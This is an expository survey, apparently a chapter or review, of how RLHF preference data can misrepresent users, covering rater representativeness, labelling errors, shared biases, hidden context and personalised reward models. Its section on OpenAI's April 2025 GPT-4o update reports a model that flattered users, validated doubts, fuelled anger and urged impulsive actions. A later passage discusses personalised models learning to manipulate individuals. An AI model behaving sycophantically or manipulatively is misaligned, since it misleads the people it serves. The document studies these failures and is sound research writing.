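Most direct comparisons build on work by Santurkar and colleagues in 2023. They put questions from US opinion surveys to language models and compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of survey respondents who chose it. The models' answers differed greatly from the public's, and models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal and highly educated people.

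Later results are less uniform. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied a similar method to seven public reward models, converting their scores for the possible answers into percentages. The match between these percentages and people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model. For PRISM participants as a whole, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups matched better were largely the same across reward models. On the US survey questions, the models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which is hard to reconcile with a general lean towards educated liberals.

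Part of the inconsistency may come from the measurements. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found in *Speak vs. Know* that one model appeared to match Mongolia better than almost any other country, although it was trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents were split almost evenly among the answers, and the model's percentages were also fairly even. A high score can therefore mean that the model and the people are both divided, and doesn't show that the model gives the most popular answer.

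The same study used two methods to get a group's opinion from a model. It asked the model to estimate the percentage of the group that would choose each answer, and it looked at which answer the model was most likely to give when told to respond as a member of the group. The two methods gave different top answers on 37% of questions. A model can estimate a population's views roughly correctly and still answer differently. The answer it gives is the more relevant measure of whether it represents what most users prefer.

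OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

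This is encouraging, but it tests written rules as one model interprets them, and ChatGPT's own answers may not follow those rules. OpenAI also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the rules, which could have raised the agreement.

A follow-up shows how much a crowd's preference can differ from an individual's. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides of a policy, that participants wrote and rated for 986 prompts. They used the criteria to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank those answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60% of the time. The higher-scoring answer also placed higher in the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. They combined the rankings by averaging each answer's position,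 which amounts to a Borda score, so the 75% doesn't directly measure agreement with majorities.

None of these comparisons can show that unrepresentative raters caused a commercial model's lean. Companies do not publish the full set of judgements used to train their models, who made them, or how much weight they had relative to other training signals. In the formula above, outsiders can estimate how groups' preferences differ, but not the make-up of the raters. They can also study public datasets and retrain open models, which shows what could happen inside a company.

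A model's political lean can also come from sources other than its raters. In one experiment from *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the model sided with very liberal Democrats over very conservative Republicans on 82% of political questions before the researchers had trained it. Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model can tell how much of its lean the raters added without data from each stage of its training.

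### Users as raters: GPT-4o in April 2025

One apparent solution to the problem of representation is to use users as raters. OpenAI did this to some extent in an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, behaviour known as sycophancy. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

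OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to the model's memory of users, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs signal.

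Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no cause for alarm, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

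In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer at the time, but not whether the advice turned out well or whether the person would still trust the model after weeks of praise. Someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may also want a model that points out when a plan is bad. Clicks on single answers capture only the first preference. The A/B test had a similar weakness, since it relied partly on the same buttons and also rewarded what pleased people quickly.

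The episode is strong evidence that approval from real users can be a poor guide to what a company should train for, but weaker evidence about what most users wanted. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users, but neither statement gives the share who disliked the update, and people who click the buttons may differ from those who don't. OpenAI concluded that a single default can't suit everyone, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities.

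Some sycophancy comes from sources other than human feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested SmolLM3, a small open model, before any preference training. On questions of opinion, its answers matched the user's stated view about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a neutral model. Preference data can strengthen this tendency, but removing the thumbs-up signal would not eliminate it.

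## Errors and unstable answers in individual judgements

Even if a developer's raters matched its users exactly, the raters' recorded choices could misstate their preferences. A rater can misread an answer or click the wrong button. Something irrelevant can sway many raters in the same direction. A rater may also have no preference and choose only because the task requires it. These choices all look the same in the dataset, but they affect the majority choice differently.

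### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The share of labels favouring A is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. In general, if a share $p$ of raters prefer A and each label is wrong with probability $e$, the share of labels favouring A is

$$q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$, so random errors shrink a majority but don't reverse it. A developer does need more labels to detect the smaller lead.

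The smaller lead still affects training because it reduces the gap between the two scores from 0.41 to 0.24. If the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model gives A in about 92% of the cases where it gives either answer. If the labels had no errors, it would give A in 98% of those cases.

Now suppose that 55% of raters prefer A, but B is longer. Because of B's length, 20% of A's supporters mistakenly choose B, while only 5% of B's supporters mistakenly choose A. The share of labels favouring A is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 46%, so the reward model scores B higher. Only 13% of the labels are wrong, fewer than in the first example, but they reverse the majority. At these error rates, more than 60% of raters must prefer A for it to win most of the labels.

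Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't correct mistakes that raters share, just as it doesn't correct for unrepresentative raters. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out shared mistakes, because people who make the same mistake agree.

### Biases that raters share

Length is a well-documented example. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. In the PRISM dataset, answers scored about 2.7 points higher on the 100-point scale for each additional 100 characters, even though Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers under about 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing ratings. But length, formatting and stock phrases together explained less than 6% of the variation in scores.

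A slight bias in the data can become a strong one in the trained model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier research in which RLHF greatly amplified a small length skew. One possible reason lies in the training objective. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the longer one scores 0.1 higher because of its length, so it wins 52.5% of comparisons. If the reference model gives both equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the longer one about 73% of the time.

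Choosing a longer answer isn't always a mistake, because it may contain more of what the user wants. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that accidental correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and that information density also matters. It tests reward models on school mathematics questions, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. Its standard is that length should not change the score when correctness is the same. This standard is clear but hard to apply to advice or contested subjects, which may have no correct answer to hold fixed.

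Correcting for length can therefore remove real preferences along with the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two kinds of correction made reward models less accurate at predicting preferences overall. The corrections also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

*BA-DPO* (2026) takes a more flexible approach. It gives each rater a separate bias on a feature that the developer names, such as length. A simple model of this kind is

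$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + b_i\,(z_A - z_B)\big),$$

where $z$ is an answer's length and $b_i$ is how strongly length sways rater $i$. Such a model can identify a rater who is unusually drawn to long answers. It can't tell from comparisons alone whether raters as a group are biased towards length or really value it. Adding $cz$ to every answer's score and subtracting $c$ from every rater's bias leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. To separate the two explanations, a developer needs other evidence, such as whether people change their minds after reading both answers carefully. The developer also has to name the right features, since *BA-DPO*'s experiments found that correcting for length left a second bias in place.

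People also share a bias towards answers that agree with them. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. This is consistent with GPT-4o becoming more sycophantic after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up signals to its training.

A confident tone, like length, could reverse a majority if it led raters to overlook mistakes. PRISM offers only indirect evidence. Answers with disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" scored about 2 points lower, and refusals about 9 points lower. This may be because people like confidence or because they dislike answers that avoid the question.

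Working conditions could also bias many raters' judgements in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that this effect is plausible and testable, but does not measure it.

### Answers without a settled preference

Correcting a biased choice assumes that the rater has a preference to recover. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine people's answers.

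Decades of survey research and psychology suggest that people's stated preferences are often unstable. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, many people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. Later studies found that offering "I don't know" as an option changed survey results sharply. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. Some people choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating. The majority preference in the same group can therefore depend on whether people are asked to choose or to rate.

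Ghafouri and colleagues divided responses into four types and applied this scheme to 44 cases in PRISM in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of response | What it means | Example, with one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
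| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The rating process fails, for example because the rater did not read the answer | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
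| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Labels from raters who have no preference can create a majority that doesn't exist among the raters. Suppose 30% of raters have no preference between A and B, and the other 70% favour A by 55 to 45. Then 38.5% of all raters prefer A and 31.5% prefer B, so neither answer has a majority. If the undecided raters choose at random, 53.5% of labels favour A. If two thirds of them pick B because it is longer, only 48.5% of labels favour A, so B appears to have a majority.

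Repeating a question can expose unstable answers, but not differences in how raters understand the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give consistent ratings while judging a different quality.

### How often ratings change

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their large score gaps, so the cases do not show how common non-attitudes are. They started with 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, each pair rated by one person. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In about half of those, the two answers were not identical, so different scores could have been reasonable.

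Kirk and colleagues compared the scores that the same person gave to identical answers in PRISM. The median difference was 1 point, and the mean was 5.8. A few large differences could have raised the mean while most scores barely changed.

It is also unclear how much time passed between the repeated ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say they came from separate occasions, but after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together, and the two could be identical. Some of the 44 cases may be side-by-side ratings, which would suggest carelessness or confusion more than a change of mind.

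The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. Errors there probably do little harm, since few users care which polite greeting they get. Constructed preferences are more worrying because they were the most common type on value-laden content.

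The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In it, 100 people in the US rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI model answered them helpfully. They rated requests rather than comparing answers, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about preference-based training.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in this dataset that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 47 of 281 cases (16.7%), the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

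The results for each pair show both kinds of error:

| Equivalent requests | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points | Average rating of each version |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

For the app, many individuals changed their ratings considerably, but the changes nearly cancelled out. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, as a consistent error in one direction would. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some people could reasonably find the higher-rated reactor prompt more dangerous because it mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing the reaction. Both averages also remain well above the middle of the scale.

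### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects group verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the participants rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is skewed towards leniency and does not simply average out.

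Varied ratings may also reflect careful judgement. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild, borderline and severe prompts, so a person who carefully distinguishes between them will give varied ratings within a theme, and this measure will count that person as inconsistent. Someone who rates everything in a theme as very harmful will look consistent and strict. The measure uses no repeated ratings, so it can't separate unstable judgement from careful distinctions.

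The researchers then simulated small groups of raters by repeatedly drawing five people for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives smaller figures. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or about 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters would flip about 11%.

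Some verdicts would flip even if the researchers removed half the raters at random, because a few votes can change a close result. Close results are unusually likely in this dataset, since Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale. The same filter would probably change fewer verdicts on everyday requests.

If filtering out inconsistent raters flips a verdict, that does not show the original was wrong. Filtering replaces the majority view of all raters with the majority view of consistent raters, who are stricter in this dataset. A developer that filtered this way could produce a model that refuses more than most users want. Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model on filtered data and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

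### Whether existing methods can cope

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better statistical models could account for these errors. They accept this for some unstable answers. A person who chooses A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for it, and a model of random choice can represent that well. But they argue that no single noise model suits all four types, since a non-attitude contains no preference to recover. The length example partly supports them, because even a model with a separate bias for each rater can't identify a bias that everyone shares.

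Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation that people weren't paying attention. Li and colleagues excluded eight of their 108 participants for failing any of three checks. The remaining 100 rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so most of them were evidently reading the prompts.

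Three checks can't rule out occasional lapses, since someone who skims one prompt in ten would pass all three about 73% of the time. The Goldman Sachs pair is a better test. If carelessness caused most of the large differences, they should be about as common for that pair as for the other two, but they were less than a quarter as common. Inattention probably explains some, but not most, of the instability.

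Another objection is that current methods work well enough. Preference-based training does learn preferences that many raters share, since InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of unseen raters fairly well. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. Large majorities can also remain majorities when labels are considerably biased. If 90% of raters prefer A, the error rates from the length example still leave about 73% of labels favouring A. The objection is weakest for close questions, where a small bias can reverse the result.

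Basic checks cost little compared with the labelling itself. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. The repeats would reveal raters who answer at random, but detecting sensitivity to wording takes more work.

### Choosing between two acceptable answers

A rater may also find both answers acceptable and still have to pick one. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues suggests this could be common. Participants accepted more than one of the three answers in 70% of their 321 evaluations, and exactly one in only 28%.

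Keeping only one winner for each prompt made opinion look more one-sided than it was. The answer in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but a majority accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. On 41% of the prompts, at least two answers tied for the most acceptances, so A's lead depended partly on how the researchers broke ties.

Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the agreement it appears to measure, because it always produces a winner. Their study doesn't test this directly, since nobody had to choose between the acceptable answers. A person can accept two answers and still firmly prefer one. When people have such preferences, a forced choice is the right way to find out which answer most of them prefer, but it doesn't show whether the losing answer was almost as welcome or completely unacceptable.

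Letting people declare a tie preserves some of this information. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from different models. About 31% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons were ties, including those where the user thought both answers were bad. In PRISM, the figure was 20% if scores within five points of each other count as a tie. Forcing a choice would turn all of these ties into wins and losses. With ties in the data, a developer can distinguish an answer that most people prefer from one that leads only among people who have a preference.

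The question itself can also change which answer people choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using tasks such as a simple driving game in which a vehicle earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. People compared two short stretches of play and could favour the one that had earned more points so far or the one that showed better decisions.

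The researchers kept the game's scoring the same but changed how they asked for preferences. Training people to use a particular criterion, or showing them the relevant numbers, brought their choices close to that criterion. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. The experiments did not involve chatbot answers, so they don't measure the size of the effect there. If chatbot raters respond in a similar way, two developers could ask the same people about the same answers and find that the majority prefers different ones.

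## Circumstances that shape a judgement but are missing from the data

A rater who never makes mistakes can prefer a short answer on Monday and a long one on Tuesday because the purpose of the question has changed. If the dataset contains only the prompt and the two answers, the two judgements look contradictory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model does not receive.

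They write $u(A,z)$ for the value a rater places on answer A in circumstances $z$. The rater picks A over B when $u(A,z)$ is larger than $u(B,z)$. Because the reward model never receives $z$, it can learn only the average over all circumstances:

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[O(A,B,z)\big],$$

where $O$ is 1 if the rater prefers A in circumstances $z$, 0 if the rater prefers B, and one half if the two are equal. Hidden context can come from four sources:

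- Unobserved facts: the rater knows something that the reward model doesn't, such as the date.
- Mixed objectives: a developer combines comparisons that raters made under different instructions, for example to choose the more helpful answer or the less harmful one.
- Different people: raters have different tastes, but the dataset doesn't identify them.
- Irrationality: a rater's judgement includes random error or shifts with the wording of the question.

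A developer could in principle record the facts, the instructions and the rater's identity and give them to the reward model, but couldn't do the same with random error.

The paper's main example is an AI assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, as the majority prefers. This saves richer students a little reading time, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college. If the reward model also received each student's income, it could score the grant information highly for the students who need it and low for the rest, and both groups would get the answer they prefer.

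### Short or detailed answers

Suppose people are chatting casually in 60% of uses, and in 90% of those they want a short answer. In the other 40% they are at work, and in 80% of those they want a detailed one. The table shows how often people get the kind of answer they want.

| How the model answers | Casual uses | Work uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Always detailed | 10% | 80% | 38% |
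| Matched to the use | 90% | 80% | 86% |
| Matched to a guess that is right 80% of the time | 74% | 68% | 72% |

If the data don't record what each user wanted the answer for, the reward model learns only from a 62–38 split in favour of short answers. Training can widen that lead until the language model almost always answers briefly, which four out of five people using it at work don't want.

Most people preferred short answers to detailed ones, but they weren't offered answers whose length matched the use. A model that always answers briefly would differ from one that matches the use only at work, where 80% would prefer the matching model. Following the overall majority therefore produces a model that is less preferred than an available alternative.

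A model can match its answers to the use only if it has information about the use or can guess it well. If its guesses are equally accurate in both settings, more than two thirds of them must be right for matching to please more people than giving short answers everywhere.

Disagreement about length is common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of disputed pairs that the researchers read, differences in the answers' level of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%. In one disputed pair, both answers addressed whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, but one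 was 356 words long and the other 53.

The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters. A rater who chose the 53-word answer may always like short answers, or may have assumed that this user was in a hurry.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without recording it. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

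$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Another version, called categorical, divides the scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each.

A wide spread suggests that an answer's value depends on something missing from the model's data. The researchers first tested this on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. These high-numbered options win about half their comparisons against both weak and strong alternatives, a pattern that no single score can reproduce. The model correctly predicted a wide spread for them.

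For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. The rest comes from hidden context.

They tested this measure on HH, Anthropic's public dataset. For half of the comparisons they used, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. With the normal distribution, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without any record of which instruction a rater had followed. But a single value of $r^2$ is hard to interpret, since 0.53 came from the combined data in one version and from the harmlessness data alone in the other.

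The researchers also used the spread to deal with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each test prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of prompts. One trained only on harmlessness made this mistake on 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The next table shows reward models trained on both kinds of data. The cautious score is the first percentile of the predicted spread, so it is low for any answer that might be very bad.

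| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores didn't help by itself, since the mean scores favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary model's scores did. The improvement came from scoring answers cautiously, which is a different aim from following the majority because it can mean rejecting an answer that most people like if a few might find it very bad. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

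### How well the spread detects disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the method on pairs that several people had judged. They measured how often a reward model ranked a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random undisputed one. Guessing would score 50%. The original method scored 55% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2. Versions trained on fuller labels, which recorded ties and strength of preference, scored between 58% and 65%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%. The spread contains some information about disagreement, but a developer who relied on it to find disputed pairs would make many mistakes.

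Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine the size of any spread, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This doesn't affect $r^2$, which is a ratio, but it makes the spread of an individual answer hard to interpret.

The proposed solution adds two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If 84% of people would place an answer above the low bar and 50% would place it above the high bar, its mean is at the high bar and its standard deviation is the distance between the bars.

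For models trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, to 78–82%, compared with 73% for the plain normal version and 72–76% for single-score models. However, a single-score model did best on a second benchmark. The extra labels came from other AI models, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' judgement rather than a better account of disagreement.

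*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) replaces the normal curve with a more flexible distribution that can have several peaks. Such a distribution would suit the short-or-detailed example, where the same answer is very good for some uses and poor for others.

Even an accurate spread of judgements doesn't explain why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices show only which way people lean overall, not whether a split reflects lasting differences, random choices or a lack of preference.

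Asking each person the same question twice and letting them abstain can separate lasting disagreement between people, changes in one person's answers, and the lack of a preference. If two people disagree much more often than one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, much of the disagreement is lasting. The share who abstain shows how many have no preference.

Asking someone the same question twice can still mislead if their context changes in between. Someone who wants short answers at home and detailed ones at work will look consistent if asked twice in one sitting, but may look random if asked on different days.

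### Telling the reward model about the context

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model the missing context along with the prompt and the answer it scores. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues argue in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) that most comparisons need this. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

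To test whether models can use such information, they had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of answers and two contexts for each pair, with a different answer preferred in each context. In one pair, both answers are essays on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the one about vitamins and history, and a student in a business competition should prefer the one about sales. Because each answer is preferred in one of the two contexts, reward models that don't see the context are right about half the time. With the context, GPT-4 Turbo was right 75% of the time, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task was right 96% of the time.

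Real users rarely supply such clear descriptions. The researchers also used real choices from Chatbot Arena. When GPT-4 generated the context from only the prompt and the answers, the smaller model's accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy rose to 91%. That figure is an upper limit, since a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal it. But the small gain without that knowledge suggests that prompts often don't show what the user needs.

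A model can ask the user about missing circumstances, though common evaluation methods discourage this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI judge score answers to ambiguous prompts. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, and those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. Covering several interpretations may sometimes be more useful, but a developer who trained on these scores would teach the model not to ask, even when one short question would clarify what the user meant.

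### Learning each user's preferences

A reward model can also infer the context from a person's earlier choices. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one network to turn a few of a user's choices into a short list of numbers, which stands for the hidden variable $z$. The reward model receives these numbers along with the answer. They train both networks to predict the user's other choices, and add a penalty that keeps the numbers close to a standard distribution so that the networks don't just memorise each user.

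One test used two simulated users, one who preferred helpful answers and one who preferred honest ones, and included only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed. The personalised model predicted 76% of choices correctly. A Bradley–Terry model got 47% and distributional preference learning got 50%, since neither takes into account which user is choosing. With four simulated users and a smaller language model, the personalised model's accuracy fell to 61%, against 53% for the two alternatives. These tests show that the method can separate users with clearly different preferences, but real people's preferences are less clear-cut. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number that a user had to answer.

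The learned variable may also contain no information about the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a user's choices. If the variable barely changes, the reward model is not using it.

Personalisation has had fairly encouraging results even with little data about each user, though a lack of such data is a common objection to it. *P-GenRM* (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena and predicted 60% of choices correctly after one earlier choice from a user, 65% after two and 73% after three. A fourth choice brought no improvement. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 write a profile of each of five simulated users from their choices. Their model's accuracy rose from 53% with no profile to 64% with a profile based on two choices and 76% with one based on 32, compared with 80% with the true profile.

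A few choices are therefore enough to help, but they leave many errors. Mistakes in the recorded choices also matter more when there are so few. If each choice has a 20% chance of being recorded wrongly, all three of a user's choices will be correct only about half the time.

Larger reward models don't solve the problem by themselves. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 7 billion parameters predicted individual preferences better than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and people's ratings of personalised answers. This may be partly because trained raters agreed only moderately about how well an answer suited somebody else.

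Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that choices alone can't reveal a new person's preferences, even with unlimited examples. They propose also recording how long people take to choose, because quick choices tend to indicate strong preferences. However, their proof concerns a simplified one-layer transformer. If each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, as they assume, ordinary logistic regression could recover that person's preferences from enough varied comparisons. The limit therefore comes from that transformer and not from the choices, although response times could still reduce the number of examples needed.

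### Arguments over personalisation

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority tastes gain and nobody loses. This holds only if the model identifies people's needs accurately. In the short-or-detailed example, a model that guesses the use correctly 80% of the time satisfies more people overall. Satisfaction rises from 20% to 68% among people at work, but among casual users, who were the majority, it falls from 90% to 74%.

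Flattery is a more serious concern. A model trained on one person's choices could learn which beliefs that person likes to hear confirmed. Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could manipulate people, trap them in filter bubbles and entrench their current values, but argues that pooled training also influences people, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show the two risks are equally large. A model that has learned one person's weaknesses can exploit them in ways a model trained for everybody cannot.

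Gârbacea's main answer is "bounded personalization", which divides a model's behaviour into three groups:

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others |

These limits also address the objection that personalisation would destroy shared standards and make models impossible to audit. An auditor could check that facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone while style varies. In practice, the boundary between style and substance is less clear. For example, satisfying a user's preference for a confident tone could mean leaving out a warning that the evidence is weak.

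Preferences can reveal a person's politics, health or finances even if the person never mentions them, which makes privacy harder to protect. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little as possible and letting users inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned. The amount of information needed depends on the problem. One question about the user's purpose can be enough for a model to tailor its answer, without keeping a long-term profile. The college assistant would need to know something about family income, but a student could choose whether to provide it.

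Personalisation doesn't remove the need to combine preferences. A new user has no history, so the developer still has to choose a default. People in the same situation can also want different things. In the example, 20% of people at work want a short answer. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) choose the best models separately for each prompt, task or user group, and still allow for disagreement within each one.

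## What a single averaged score does to disagreement

Even if the raters match the users, make no mistakes and all judge in the same circumstances, they can still want different answers. Without information about who is choosing, a reward model has to give each answer a single score for everybody. If there are only two answers, the one most raters prefer gets the higher score. But with three or more, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda score, and a majority may prefer one of the other answers to the top-ranked one.

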